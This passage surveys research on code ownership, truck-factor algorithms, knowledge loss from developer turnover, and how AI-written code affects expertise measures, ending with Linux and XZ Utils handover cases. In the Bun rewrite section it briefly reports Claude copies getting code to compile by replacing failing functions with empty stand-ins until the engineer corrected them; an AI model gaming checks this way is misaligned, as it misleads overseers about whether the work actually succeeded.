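The difficulty of the code may be the most serious problem, because none of these measures captures it well. Code that keeps memory operations in the right order can be short and have few branches, yet be very hard to change safely. If it is also central, people from all over the project will need to change it. It would then have many minor contributors and many bugs even if each contributor were as careful as the owner.

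Older studies outside this line of work were also divided. Meneely and colleagues linked contributions from less focused developers to more security errors, but separate studies by Weyuker and colleagues and by Graves and colleagues found no strong relationship between the number of contributors and defects. Thongtanunam and Tantithamthavorn, who cite all three studies, suspect that different ways of measuring ownership explain some of the disagreement.

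The disagreement is also partly about what counts as a measure of ownership. Foucault and his co-authors concluded in 2015 that ownership added little beyond the number of developers, but Bird and colleagues had treated the number of developers as one of their ownership measures. Greiler's study and Koana's both found that number to be among the best predictors of defects. It is fairly safe to say that files with more contributors tend to have more bugs. The evidence that minor contributors are a problem in their own right is strong for Windows, weak for the open-source projects Foucault studied, and stronger for Qt and OpenStack, where the researchers could tell which minor authors were experienced reviewers.

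None of these researchers assigned owners to files at random, so they can't show that giving a file to one person would prevent bugs. Microsoft's researchers recommended more testing and review for code with weak ownership. That makes sense for a file that dozens of people have each changed once, whether those people introduced the bugs or the file is simply hard to work on. Reserving the file for a single owner would help only if the many contributors caused the bugs, and it would leave one more part of the program dependent on one person.

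## Truck factor: how many departures a project can stand

A project has a problem if the single owner of a file leaves. The *truck factor* measures this risk as the smallest number of people whose departure would put the project in serious trouble. The name refers to someone being hit by a truck, but people may also quit. Programmers also call the measure the bus factor, and some prefer the lottery factor, because a colleague who wins the lottery may leave too. A truck factor of one means that the project depends on a single person.

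To compute a truck factor, researchers must decide what counts as serious trouble for a project and who counts as knowing the code. These choices greatly affect the result. Published figures for Linux include 57 and 604.

### Origins

In 1994, an employee of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology posted a fake news item to the mailing list of the Python programming language. It announced the unexpected death of Guido van Rossum, Python's creator, and cast suspicion on fans of a rival language, Tcl. The employee had just come from a meeting where the main objection to using Python was that it depended on van Rossum. *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (Avelino, Passos and colleagues, 2016) gives the post as an early example of worry about depending on one person, years before the term "truck factor" became common among Extreme Programming teams.

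Those teams were especially interested in the idea, because a project in which everybody changes all the code should not depend on any one person. But James Coplien, who argued for strong ownership, also defined the idea, in terms of a bus, according to *Bus Factor In Practice* (Jabrayilzade, Tüzün and colleagues, 2022).

Zazworka and colleagues were probably the first to turn the idea into a formal rule, in 2010. They wanted to check whether teams followed Extreme Programming, and tried the rule on five small student projects. They counted everyone who had ever edited a file as knowing it, and looked for the smallest group of people whose departure would leave too many files that nobody knew. One problem is that someone who corrected a spelling mistake counts as knowing the file. Another is that the number of possible groups grows very fast, passing a billion with 30 developers. Ricca and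 colleagues found that the method ran into difficulties on projects with more than about 30 developers. Of the 133 projects that Avelino and colleagues wanted to measure, 122 were larger than that.

### The algorithm

Avelino and colleagues' method needs only a copy of the project's git repository:

1. List the current source files, leaving out documentation, images and libraries copied from other projects.
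2. Merge the identities of people who appear under several names. Two entries count as one person if they share an e-mail address or if their names differ by at most one character.
3. Collect the changes to each file, following it through renames.
4. Find each file's authors with the degree of authorship and the cut-offs of 0.75 and 3.293.
5. Remove the person who is an author of the most files. Repeat until fewer than half of the files still have an author. The truck factor is the number of people removed.

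Suppose a project has ten files. Ann is an author of files 1 to 5, Bob of files 4 to 7 and Cal of files 8 to 10.

| Who has left | Files that still have an author |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 of 10 |
| Ann | 7 of 10 |
| Ann and Bob | 3 of 10 |

The algorithm removes Ann first because she has the most files. Bob still covers files 4 and 5, so only three files lose their last author. When it removes Bob too, coverage falls to 30 per cent and the algorithm stops, giving a truck factor of 2.

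Always removing the top author is fast, but it can miss the smallest group. Suppose instead that Ann and Bob are both authors of files 1 to 4, while Cal alone wrote files 5 to 7 and Dee alone wrote files 8 to 10. If Cal and Dee left, six of the ten files would have no author, so the true minimum is 2. The algorithm gives 3, because it removes Ann and Bob, who have four files each, before it removes Cal. Removing people who share their files with somebody else uses up removals but leaves few files without an author.

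### Plug-ins

Now suppose that Ann, Bob and Cal's project accepts plug-ins, and ten strangers contribute one file each, bringing the total to 20. After Ann and Bob leave, 13 files still have an author. Cal's departure reduces this to ten, which is exactly half, so the algorithm also has to remove one of the plug-in authors. The truck factor has risen from 2 to 4, although none of the newcomers knows anything about the core. If Ann and Bob left, seven of the core's ten files would still have no author.

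(Small details of the rule matter at this scale. In the version Cury and Avelino describe for their Knowledge Islands tool, the algorithm stops when coverage is half or less, so the answer would be 3.)

Homebrew, a program for installing other software on Apple computers, is a real and much more extreme case. Its contributors write thousands of *formulas*, each a short recipe for installing one program. Avelino and colleagues calculated a truck factor of 250 for Homebrew with the formulas and 2 without them.

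They left the formulas out, and for the same reason excluded the drivers from Linux, since the kernel doesn't depend on any particular driver. Without them, Linux had a truck factor of 57. Excluding drivers is reasonable for judging whether Linux as a whole will survive, but less so for the owner of an Acer Aspire One, whose fan driver has one maintainer. Deciding what belongs to the core also requires knowledge of the project, which an outsider running the algorithm may not have.

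### How low the estimates are

The 133 projects in the 2016 study were among the most popular on GitHub in six groups of programming languages. Of these, 45 had a truck factor of 1 and 42, including the search engine Elasticsearch, had a truck factor of 2, so 65 per cent had 2 or less. Linux had the highest value, followed by Faker with 23 and a central part of Android with 19. Git had 12 and Rails, a toolkit for building websites, had 9.

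Faker's many plug-ins probably also explain its second place, since Avelino and colleagues mention excluding plug-in code only for Linux, Homebrew and a sister project of Homebrew.

In a larger study, *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019) ran the same algorithm on 1,932 popular projects and found even lower values. The truck factor was 1 in 57 per cent of the projects and 2 in another 25 per cent, and fewer than 6 per cent had a value above 5. The highest was 26, for the software behind the edX online courses. At least once, 16 per cent of the projects had lost all the key developers counted in their truck factor.

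### Asking the developers

For the 2016 study, Avelino and colleagues checked their results by posting questions on the public issue pages of 114 projects. They named the people the algorithm had identified and asked whether these were the main developers and whether the project would be in trouble without them. Developers of 67 projects replied. The researchers kept the 62 projects in which at least one of the ten biggest contributors had answered.

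| Answer | Are these the main developers? | Would losing them mean trouble? |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | 31 | 24 |
| Partly agree | 18 | 6 |
| Disagree | 9 | 27 |
| Unclear | 4 | 5 |

Excluding unclear answers, 84 per cent of respondents agreed at least partly about who the main developers were, but only 53 per cent agreed at least partly that losing them would mean trouble. Only 42 per cent agreed fully that it would, and even they included a Bitcoin developer who thought losing two colleagues would be serious but not fatal.

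The algorithm is fairly good at finding the people who have done the most work, but much worse at predicting what would happen without them, which is what the truck factor is supposed to measure.

The 84 per cent may also be too high, because the developers were shown a list of names and asked if it was right, and it is easier to agree with a list than to produce one. Jabrayilzade and colleagues instead asked engineers at the software company JetBrains to name the key people on their own projects. Of the people the algorithms picked, 64 per cent were on the engineers' lists, and the algorithms found only 39 per cent of the people the engineers had named. That comparison covered just eight projects.

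### Stale authors, trivial files and successors

Most of the developers who rejected the list of names said that other people now ran the project. The algorithm can miss such changes because the degree of authorship takes no account of time. Daniel could still count as the key developer of a project made up of files like fan.c. In AndroidAnnotations, a tool for Android programmers, the algorithm picked two people credited with 41 and 26 per cent of the files, but one of them was no longer active. A developer suggested adding two others who had made many recent commits and were credited with 9 and 17 per cent. A truck factor that includes people who have already left is too high, because they can't leave again.

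Some developers wanted the algorithm to count only the past year's commits. That would remove Daniel, but it would also leave every file untouched for a year without an author. Other developers argued that this wouldn't matter, because a stable file no longer needs its author. That is true only until the file has to change. If somebody proposes deleting the delay in fan.c, the project will need its author's knowledge again.

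The algorithm also treats every file as equally important, so a forgotten test helper has the same weight as the scheduler. Excluding plug-ins corrects for this only crudely. According to Cury and Avelino, BFSig, a later tool by Haratian and colleagues, accounts for each component's importance.

The most common objection, raised by developers in 21 of the 27 projects that disagreed that departures would cause trouble, was that somebody else would take over. Some had evidence. The main author of Homebrew-Cask had already left, and a developer reported that the project was fine because it had thorough documentation and people willing to explain the rules to newcomers. In Metrics, a library for measuring how programs perform, some problems went unsolved for a long time after the main author left, until another developer offered to maintain it. PocketHub, an app for using GitHub on Android phones,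 fared worse. One GitHub employee was the author of 78 per cent of its files. After GitHub gave it up, only three people worked on it, in their spare time, and it had hardly any commits.

These cases suggest that the truck factor measures how many people a project relies on now, which is different from how many it can do without. A project that three newcomers could learn in a month is safer than one that takes years to learn, even if both have a truck factor of 1. The commit history doesn't show how hard the code is to learn. When Avelino and colleagues asked what would reduce the harm of losing key developers, documentation was the most common answer, with 36 mentions compared with 15 for an active community, but their algorithm excludes documentation in its first step.

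### Bus factor at JetBrains

According to Jabrayilzade and colleagues' summary, *A Comparison of Three Algorithms for Computing Truck Factors* (Ferreira, Valente and Ferreira, 2017) found Avelino's algorithm the most accurate, slightly ahead of one by Cosentino and colleagues. The study used 35 open-source projects and asked the developers whether they agreed with the output of Avelino's algorithm, which may have given that algorithm an advantage. All the algorithms did worse on projects with a high truck factor, so a figure for Linux deserves less trust than one for a small library. In a third of the projects, some of the key people had made few commits but had contributed by reviewing code, writing tests or documentation, looking after tools and talking to people, much as Joon did.

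Jabrayilzade and colleagues at JetBrains and Bilkent University tried to credit such people. Their version of the degree of authorship adds points for reviewing a commit, at half the rate for writing one, and for time spent in meetings with the commit's author within a week of the commit. All of this credit halves about every five months. The rest of the algorithm works like Avelino's and also stops at half the files.

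They tested both algorithms on 13 JetBrains projects, using estimates from 14 engineers. The average error was 5.46 people for the new algorithm and 5.80 for the old one. The gain is very small, and both errors are large for a number that is usually 1 or 2 in open-source projects. The engineers also disagreed widely about the large projects. In seven of the eight projects where engineers had named key people, both algorithms picked the same people in the same order, mainly because there was little review data. The test therefore can't show how much reviews would help if a company had good records of them.

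The same paper reports a survey of 269 engineers, most of them from outside JetBrains. In the previous year, 63 per cent had worked on at least one project they felt was at high risk of being left with nobody who understood it. Only 19 per cent had ever worked on a project where somebody told them the bus factor.

Most of the engineers thought a project would be in trouble before 20 per cent of its files had been abandoned. Avelino's algorithm and JetBrains's both count departures until more than half the files are abandoned. Under the engineers' 20 per cent limit, the truck factor of the ten-file project would be 1, because Ann's departure alone leaves three files without an author. If the engineers are right, the published truck factors are too high, even though they are already low.

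Engineers also told Jabrayilzade and colleagues that a single number suits medium-sized teams best. Members of a team of six already know who knows what, and a large project can stall when one critical module loses its last expert, whatever the project's overall truck factor. Linux had a truck factor of 57, yet many entries in its MAINTAINERS file name only one person. Knowledge Islands therefore calculates a truck factor for every folder and marks experts who have made no commits for a year. *Bus Factor Explorer* (Klimov, Derakhshanfar and colleagues, 2024) describes a web tool from JetBrains researchers that takes a similar approach. It maps the files and subsystems at risk and can simulate departures.

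Some of the engineers surveyed were uneasy about the lists of key people, which may make those named feel irreplaceable and those left out feel undervalued. The researchers advised against treating the tool's results as a definitive measure of a project's health.

### Subtracting the code that AI wrote

All these methods treat a commit as a sign that its author knows something about the code. AI tools make that sign less reliable, because a person can now commit a thousand lines without having written or read them.

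Cury and Avelino (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models*, estimated how much generative AI might change truck factors. They searched GitHub for source files in which developers had left a link to a ChatGPT conversation, and compared the code in the conversation with the lines added in the same commit. Among files with any copied lines, the share of copied code averaged 39 per cent, with a median of 31 per cent.

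They then took 24 well-known projects and assumed that between 10 and 50 per cent of each developer's files contained AI-written code. In those files, they took away 39 per cent of the lines from every commit the developer had made and recalculated the truck factor. They used Avelino's algorithm with the degree of expertise, which counts lines, instead of the degree of authorship. These are some of the results:

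| Project | No AI-written code | 10% of files affected | 50% of files affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 604 | 593 | 564 |
| Rails | 455 | 399 | 374 |
| VS Code | 18 | 17 | 16 |
| React | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Vue | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Of the 120 recalculated values, 87 changed, and all but one of those fell. The median drop was two people.

The assumptions are rough. The 39 per cent comes mostly from tiny repositories with a single contributor, and it leaves out files where nothing matched. Cury and Avelino also subtracted it from commits made years before ChatGPT existed. They erred in the other direction by counting only exact copies, so they treated a line with one changed variable name as the developer's own.

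The drops are small largely because the formula gives credit for creating a short file recently, whoever wrote its contents. Suppose again that Daniel created fan.c and added 450 of its 500 lines yesterday, which gives him a score of 5.14. If an AI tool wrote 39 per cent of those lines, his score falls to 5.02. If the tool wrote all of them, he still scores 3.72, slightly more than the 3.70 he would have nine years after writing them all himself.

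The first column of the table is more worrying than the others because its truck factors are far higher than those in the 2016 study. Rails rose from 9 to 455 and Linux from 57 to 604, though the earlier Linux figure leaves out drivers. Rails has gained contributors since 2016, but hardly enough to explain a fiftyfold rise. People can score highly on the degree of expertise with only small recent changes, so many more people probably count as experts on each file. The choice of formula changed the truck factor far more than the simulated AI code did.

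### Whether people understand the code they accept

Wheeler (2026), in *The Substrate Collapse*, argues that weighting commits differently can't correct the truck factor for code written by AI agents. Writing code used to force people to understand it at least briefly, so a commit was usable, if imperfect, evidence of knowledge. A person who merges a module written by an AI agent may understand all, part or none of it, and the commit looks the same in each case. Wheeler concludes that the truck factor, the degree of authorship and related measures are meaningless for such code, because the commit history never contained the information they need.

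The argument is strong where only the commit history is available. Subtracting AI-written lines requires knowing which ones they are, and the Linux developers have agreed to stop labelling AI-assisted patches. But Wheeler also rejects corrections based on how deeply people reviewed a change or how long they worked with the code, arguing that these too are functions of authorship. That is wrong, because Joon's reviews of fan.c are separate evidence from Daniel's commits. Review records also proved useful in the study of Qt and OpenStack.

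Tests of the degree of authorship showed that the link between commits and knowledge was already weak before AI tools. AI-written code probably weakens it further, but how much still has to be measured, and Wheeler presents no new data.

The recent studies Wheeler cites measured speed, so they bear on the question only indirectly. In a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, experienced developers working on code they knew well were about 19 per cent slower with AI tools, but believed they had been about 20 per cent faster. METR could not get a reliable estimate from its follow-up with 2026 tools, partly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and it now thinks the tools probably do speed people up. If developers misjudge their understanding as badly as they misjudged their speed, the surveys of self-rated knowledge that researchers used to calibrate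 and test the formulas will be unreliable too.

A 2026 study by Liu and colleagues examined hundreds of thousands of commits labelled as AI-written. The AI tools removed more superficial flaws than they added, but they added more runtime bugs than they removed and introduced security problems at nearly twice the rate they fixed them. The study measured the code and did not directly examine the people who accepted it. Wheeler also cites a controlled experiment by Sankaranarayanan (2026), in which code generation reduced people's comprehension while the usual measures of output still looked good. A countermeasure protected comprehension. This experiment is the most relevant of these studies to the question, but it concerns individuals working on small pieces of code.

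Wheeler proposes testing people's knowledge directly. Someone who understands a program should be able to predict what it will do with new input, find where a given change belongs, and explain why the code is the way it is. Joon would pass such a test on fan.c, and Petra would not. Nobody has a way to run these tests continuously across a whole team and a large program, and Wheeler doesn't offer one. But the essay does make a testable prediction. Teams with a high truck factor and a poor grasp of their code should have trouble fixing failures, and this trouble should not be predictable from the truck factor.

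### One engineer and a million lines

Bun, a program for running JavaScript outside a web browser, may provide a test. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in the programming language Zig, and by 2026 it had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. In May 2026 he moved all of it to Rust, another language, in eleven days. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he supervised up to 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude model at once. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in the story.

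Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate Zig patterns into Rust, and had the result written up as a guide. For each file, one copy of Claude then wrote the Rust version and two others looked for faults in it. Sumner watched the output and changed the instructions when something went wrong, such as when the model was getting code to compile by replacing the functions that failed with empty stand-ins. He merged the Rust code after Bun's whole test suite, with more than a million checks, had passed on every platform.

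The change added 1,009,272 lines. At 500 lines an hour, the speed used earlier for Linux, reading them would take a full working year. Sumner writes that he read a lot of the code next to the original, and otherwise checked that the copies of Claude reviewing it were catching discrepancies and enforcing the guide. He knew the old program and the translation process better than the new code.

He argues that this is enough to maintain Bun, because anyone who understands the Zig code will understand a mechanical translation of it. The two versions do look very similar, but he also reports 19 known regressions, all since fixed, and says most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one, a line that checks an assumption also added a file to a list. Zig runs such a line in every build, but Rust's equivalent is left out of the finished product, so the file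 was never added. Knowing the Zig version would not have helped anyone spot this bug, and might have made it harder to spot.

The port works well enough for everyday use. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, searched the installed copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and found the version number of the new Bun and the names of 563 Rust files. Sumner says hardly anyone noticed the switch. That is good evidence that the tests are sound, but it doesn't show how many people could fix the Rust code if the tests missed a bug.

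Avelino's algorithm could not show it either. Git would probably treat the Rust files as new, because so few of their lines match the Zig originals. Everyone who wrote the Zig code would then lose their authorship, including people who still know exactly how that part of Bun works. The algorithm would credit nearly all of the translated code to Sumner if the commits are in his name, or to an AI tool if they are in the tool's name. Either way, the truck factor would be 1.

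## What is lost when developers leave

The truck factor is a forecast, but people often leave large projects, so researchers can also study what happened afterwards. *Knowledge loss* is code that no active developer knows because the people who knew it have left. Researchers can't measure lost knowledge directly, so they count lines and files instead.

### Counting abandoned files

*Using Software Archaeology to Measure Knowledge Loss in Software Projects* (Izquierdo-Cortazar, Robles and colleagues, 2009) counted *orphaned* lines, those last edited by a developer who had since left. As summarized in *Impact of Developer Turnover on Quality in Open-Source Software* (Foucault, Palyart and colleagues, 2015), the study found that the remaining developers maintained such code in some projects and tried to get rid of it in others.

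*Quantifying and Mitigating Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss* (Rigby, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) measures knowledge loss in files rather than lines, in Google's Chrome browser and a telecommunications system at Avaya. Developers count as gone after their last commit. The study leaves out the most recent year of history, so that everybody it counts as gone had been absent for at least a year. A file is *abandoned* when people who have gone were the last to change at least 90 per cent of its lines. The knowledge loss for a quarter is the number of files that became abandoned in those three months.

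Daniel wrote 450 of the 500 lines in fan.c. If active developers wrote the other 50, his share is exactly 90 per cent and the file counts as abandoned from the day of his last commit. If somebody then corrects a spelling mistake in one of his comments, his share drops to 89.8 per cent and the file counts as recovered, although nobody has learned anything new about why the fan waits. Joon knew why all along, so the file should never have counted as abandoned.

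Nassif and Robillard (2017) repeated the study in *Revisiting Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Software Projects*. They accept that the measure misses reviewers and documentation experts, but argue that 90 per cent is a high threshold and that errors about single lines matter less across a whole file. Their defence seems fair for comparing one quarter with another, though it is a poor reason to trust the result for any particular file.

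### Ordinary quarters and bad ones

An average can hide the losses that do the most damage, so banks also estimate how bad a rare bad day could be. Rigby and colleagues borrowed two of their measures. *Knowledge at risk* is the number of abandoned files that a project exceeds only in its worst 5 per cent of quarters. *Expected shortfall* is the average loss in those worst quarters. Nassif and Robillard calculated the same figures for eight open-source projects, including Chromium (the open-source version of Chrome) and a copy of the Linux kernel kept by the makers of the Raspberry Pi computer. These are some of the results, in files per quarter:

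| Project | Quarters | Median | Mean | Knowledge at risk | Expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avaya (Rigby and colleagues) | 8 | 130 | 209 | 642 | 797 |
| Chrome (Rigby and colleagues) | 17 | 132 | 194 | 444 | 709 |
| Chromium (Nassif and Robillard) | 22 | 194 | 268 | 682 | 700 |
| Linux (Nassif and Robillard) | 27 | 233 | 297 | 577 | 1,218 |
| GIMP, an image editor (Nassif and Robillard) | 68 | 0 | 6 | 25 | 65 |

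Linux had about 35,000 files in this count, so it lost a little under 1 per cent of them in an average quarter and about 3.5 per cent in a very bad one. GIMP usually lost none, but in its worst quarters it lost more than ten times its average.

The last two columns are the least reliable. Five per cent of Avaya's eight quarters is less than half a quarter, so the figure comes from the tail of a smooth curve that the researchers fitted to eight points. The two estimates of knowledge at risk for Chrome are 444 and 682. Nassif and Robillard think the different periods can explain the gap, but it may also show how much such estimates can vary. The general pattern is more reliable. In nearly all the projects, losses were mild in most quarters and far worse in a few, and this held when Nassif and Robillard used two-week periods instead of quarters.

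Rigby and colleagues also simulated random departures. For each quarter, they kept the record of who had last changed each line, but replaced the actual leavers with the same number of developers picked at random, and repeated this 1,000 times. They sampled the core developers, who did 80 per cent of the project's work, separately from everyone else, because the many people who contribute once and leave would otherwise have distorted the result.

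The random departures generally led to the loss of more files than the real ones, probably because people who have put a lot into a project are less likely to leave it. In a further simulation, Rigby and colleagues removed random groups of between one and 200 people, and concluded that simple truck factor estimates exaggerate the danger. But the truck factor measures a different risk. Its algorithm deliberately removes the most important authors first, so it ought to give a worse result than removing people at random.

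Linux was the exception in the replication. Its actual losses were about as large as the random ones, so it didn't show the tendency of heavily involved people to stay, which seems to protect other projects. Nassif and Robillard couldn't explain why.

In seven of the eight projects, at least a quarter of the abandoned files were still abandoned two years later, and in five projects more than half were. This could mean neglect, or just that the files worked and nobody needed to change them. Small files were more likely to be abandoned than large ones, so weighting each file by its length generally made the losses smaller.

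### Projects that lost all their key developers

A project can carry on after losing the developers who knew a few hundred of its files. Losing everyone in its truck factor group is more serious. Avelino and colleagues studied 1,932 popular GitHub projects and found that this had happened to 315 of them at least once.

The researchers recalculated each project's truck factor every year. They counted a key developer as gone if their last commit came at least a year before the project's most recent one. They chose that limit after looking at the gaps between commits of key developers who came back. A one-year rule would have wrongly counted 18 per cent of them as gone at some point, compared with 5 per cent for a two-year rule. The one-year rule still did best on a test that also gave credit for the errors each limit corrected.

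But if a project's only developer stops and nobody else commits anything, the most recent commit is still hers, so under this rule the project doesn't count as having lost her. Projects that died completely are therefore missing from the 315, and the survival rate is probably too high.

Of the 315 projects, 128 (41 per cent) survived, meaning that at least one new person later joined the key developers. Exactly one person joined in 86 per cent of the survivors, and 64 per cent of the survivors found someone within a year. In 52 per cent of the survivors, all the new key developers had contributed to the project before the old ones left. In 41 per cent they were all newcomers, and the remaining 7 per cent had both.

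Having many key developers did not always protect a project. PointCloudLibrary, a program for processing three-dimensional scans, had six, all of whom had started in its first year, 2011. Five had stopped by May 2014, and the last stopped in June 2015. Projects that recovered from losing their key developers had fewer contributors overall, with a median of 32 against 47 for those that didn't recover, and were about a year younger. The projects that didn't recover still received a median of 126 further commits, so people went on sending small fixes to code that nobody had taken charge of.

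Avelino and colleagues then e-mailed 144 of the new key developers and got 33 replies. Of the 30 who answered the question, 18 had thought the project was at risk of being discontinued. The most common reason for stepping in was that they used the program themselves (17 of 32). One decided to fix the program's bugs after struggling with them in his own products. The help they mentioned most often was having friendly and active owners (12 of 29).

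When asked what had got in their way, seven of 27 respondents named lack of time. Five had trouble getting permission to commit to the main repository, in some cases because the people who could have given it were absent. Only three mentioned a lack of experience. These answers don't show that abandoned code is easy to understand, because the survey covered only people who had succeeded. It left out anyone who gave up because they couldn't make sense of the code.

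### Whether departures lead to defects

Audris Mockus, one of Rigby's co-authors, found in 2010 that recent departures from an organisation were associated with a higher probability of customer-reported faults, according to It Will Never Work in Theory's *Organizational Volatility and Its Effects on Software* (2011). Newcomers made no apparent difference, perhaps because they get simple tasks at first.

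Foucault and colleagues expected something similar in open source but found nearly the opposite. They divided five projects (Angular.JS, Ansible, Jenkins, JQuery and Rails) into modules and compared two successive six-month periods. For each module, they separately totalled the lines changed by people who had just joined the project, people who had just left and people who stayed. They identified bug fixes by hand because the best automatic methods were right only about 50 to 60 per cent of the time.

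Foucault and colleagues found that modules where newcomers had done more work needed more bug fixes for their size, and the relationship was statistically clear in three of the five projects. The work of people who had left had no clear relationship with bugs in any of the projects. However, the work of people who stayed was also associated with bugs in four projects, so newcomers may have worked where there was most to do. Foucault and colleagues tried to separate these two explanations with a regression but reported that it gave no usable results.

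*The impact of knowledge loss on software projects*, a thesis on Avaya and Chrome, found that more departures and more arrivals in Chrome were both associated with fewer defects after release. It describes this result as unexpected.

| Studied | More departures | More arrivals |
|---|---|---|
| One industrial project (Mockus) | More defects | No clear change |
| Five open-source projects (Foucault and colleagues) | No clear change | More bug fixes |
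| Chrome (the thesis) | Fewer defects | Fewer defects |

These results may not conflict, because "leaving" meant very different things. In the open-source projects, at least 80 per cent of the developers at any time had either just arrived or were about to go, and only 8 to 19 per cent stayed from one six-month period to the next. Most of them took very little knowledge with them, whereas an employee who leaves a company after ten years takes a lot. Still, the Chrome result counts against the claim that turnover damages software in general, and nobody has convincingly explained it.

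Some losses would not show up in files. Gentoo is a Linux distribution, a complete system built around the kernel, and its volunteers sort incoming bug reports before developers fix them. *The Rise and Fall of a Central Contributor* (Zanetti, Scholtes and colleagues, 2013) analysed ten years of Gentoo's bug tracker and found a period in which most of the community's interactions went through one person, who then left unexpectedly. A related study, *The Role of Emotions in Contributors Activity* (2013), gives her the pseudonym Alice. She became active in October 2004, gradually became the most central contributor, and made her last contribution on 29 March 2008. The researchers describe significant changes in the community's performance after this period of centralisation.

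Alice knew which reports mattered and who could deal with them. Git blame doesn't record who passed a report to the right developer, so Rigby's method could show little knowledge loss in the quarter when she left, even though everyone at Gentoo relied on her.

### What developers miss afterwards

For *Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Practice*, Robillard (2021) interviewed 27 developers and managers at three companies, who described 41 situations in which they had needed knowledge that only a few colleagues had, or that nobody had any more. Much of what they missed was the reason behind the code, including what it was supposed to do. One manager wanted to know what a former colleague had been trying to do. Others couldn't tell whether a customer was complaining about a fault or about something the original designer had intended.

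They also missed small tricks for tracking down problems, and knowledge of the customer's business. Recovering such knowledge could take days. One developer worked more than eight hours a day for three or four days to understand where a fault lay. In another case, a team had to consult product owners and several groups of developers, who each knew a little, before changing a single line.

File counts treat a departure as sudden, complete and permanent, but Robillard's interviewees described many other kinds. A retired developer sent his successor written notes because he finally had the time. People who had moved to another team in the same company sometimes couldn't help, because they had forgotten a feature they built ten years earlier. At one company, a client cut four full-time developers to a few hours a month, and they forgot things they had never written down. Holidays also caused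 trouble when a request came in that only the absent person knew how to handle.

A count based on commits would misjudge most of these cases. It would record no loss for the developers working a few hours a month, as long as they kept committing, and a full loss for the retired man who was still answering questions. The two methods also differ on when a loss ends. Rigby and colleagues treat it as over when active developers have changed enough lines. For the people Robillard interviewed, it ended when somebody could explain the code again, which might take weeks, or might never happen if they guessed wrongly about what its author had meant.

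The interviews have their own bias. Robillard asked for cases in which knowledge was missing, so he heard about few departures that did no harm, and 27 people can't show how common any of this is. Counts are better for comparing projects or quarters, while interviews are better for finding out what a project should try to save. Both suggest that colleagues often still have the knowledge. Wilson (2021) reports in *Quantifying and mitigating turnover-induced knowledge loss* that 81 per cent of the developers who took over abandoned files at Avaya had at least a year's experience. In Chrome the figure was 54 per cent, and only 16 per cent of the files went to people in their first quarter on the project.

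### Handovers in Linux

Linux maintainers usually give some warning before they step down, and many stay involved afterwards. Darrick Wong maintained XFS, a file system (the code that organises files on a disk), until 2023. When he stepped down, he wrote a description of the job that is now part of the kernel documentation. It splits the job into roles including reviewer, testing lead, bug triager, release manager and community manager. Chandan Babu took over as release manager, and Wong kept working on XFS code.

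The list makes a successor's task clearer and smaller, because nobody has to take on all the roles at once. It includes very little about how XFS works, but that was hardly necessary, since the person who could explain it was still around to ask.

Kalle Valo, who had looked after Linux's wireless drivers for about ten years, stepped down early in 2025 without a successor. Johannes Berg, who already maintained the core wireless code, began handling the drivers' patches too. As at Avaya, the work went to an experienced colleague rather than a newcomer. That is good for quality, but it leaves one maintainer with two jobs, and the next departure will do more harm. Stoakes, by contrast, had four people to pass his memory-management reviewing to.

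In January 2026 the developers added a plan to the kernel documentation for managing Torvalds's own repository if its maintainers become unable or unwilling to continue. Within 72 hours, the organiser of the last Maintainers Summit must open a discussion with the people who attended it. The chair of the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board is the backup for this role. The attendees and the board then meet to decide how to manage the repository, and have two weeks to tell the wider community what happens next.

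The plan settles who will choose a successor but doesn't name one. This is useful because a project without an agreed procedure could spend months arguing over the choice. Someone else can do the technical work, as Greg Kroah-Hartman did in 2018 when he finished Linux 4.19 while Torvalds took a break. But no procedure can hand over the judgement Torvalds has built up about maintainers such as Helgaas. A replacement would have to trust the same maintainers on somebody else's word, or read far more code.

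Maintainers can also trust the wrong person. XZ Utils, a set of file-compression tools included in most Linux distributions, had depended for years on one unpaid maintainer, Lasse Collin. A contributor using the name Jia Tan began sending useful patches in 2021. Other accounts, probably fake, complained about slow progress and pressed Collin, who had written publicly about his mental health problems, to share control. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer, and the versions released in February and March 2024 contained a backdoor that could have let its author into other people's computers. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found it because remote logins on his machine were taking about half a second too long.

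Jia Tan, who planted a backdoor in XZ Utils, was an experienced contributor who knew the code and had taken on some of the work of an overworked sole maintainer. Most of the surviving GitHub projects were rescued by finding such a contributor, so XZ Utils would count as a success by the measures in this section. Five of the new maintainers in Avelino's survey complained about how hard it was to get commit access, but the XZ case is a reason for owners to be slow in granting it.

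### Which remedies work

The most obvious remedy is to write things down. According to Nassif and Robillard's summary, *Mitigating the Impact of Member Turnover in Information Systems Development Projects*, by Pee, Kankanhalli and colleagues, compared remedies from earlier work and found two useful, planning for successors and keeping a store of written knowledge.

Robillard's interviewees agreed that a good design document can replace an expert, but few of them had one. The documents they found were out of date, too general or scattered over several formats. One company deleted a departing employee's files, including the recordings of the handover sessions. One developer sometimes had to ask an expert where the documentation was. *Learning From Software Failures* (2025) reports similar problems at a national space research centre. Six of the ten interviewees there said that developers often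 came and went and took their knowledge of past failures with them. One interviewee had saved a lot of time with notes from colleagues, but another described a wiki with so many pages and such poor search that nobody could find anything.

Part of the problem is that people don't know which facts their successors will need. Daniel could have written twenty pages about fan.c and left out the slow temperature sensor because it seemed obvious to him. A developer at one of the companies Robillard studied described a habit that takes less work. Reviewers there ask for a comment whenever the purpose of a piece of code isn't obvious, so someone unfamiliar with the code points out what needs explaining while the author can still explain it. In fan.c, a one-line comment above the delay would have been enough to record the reason for it.

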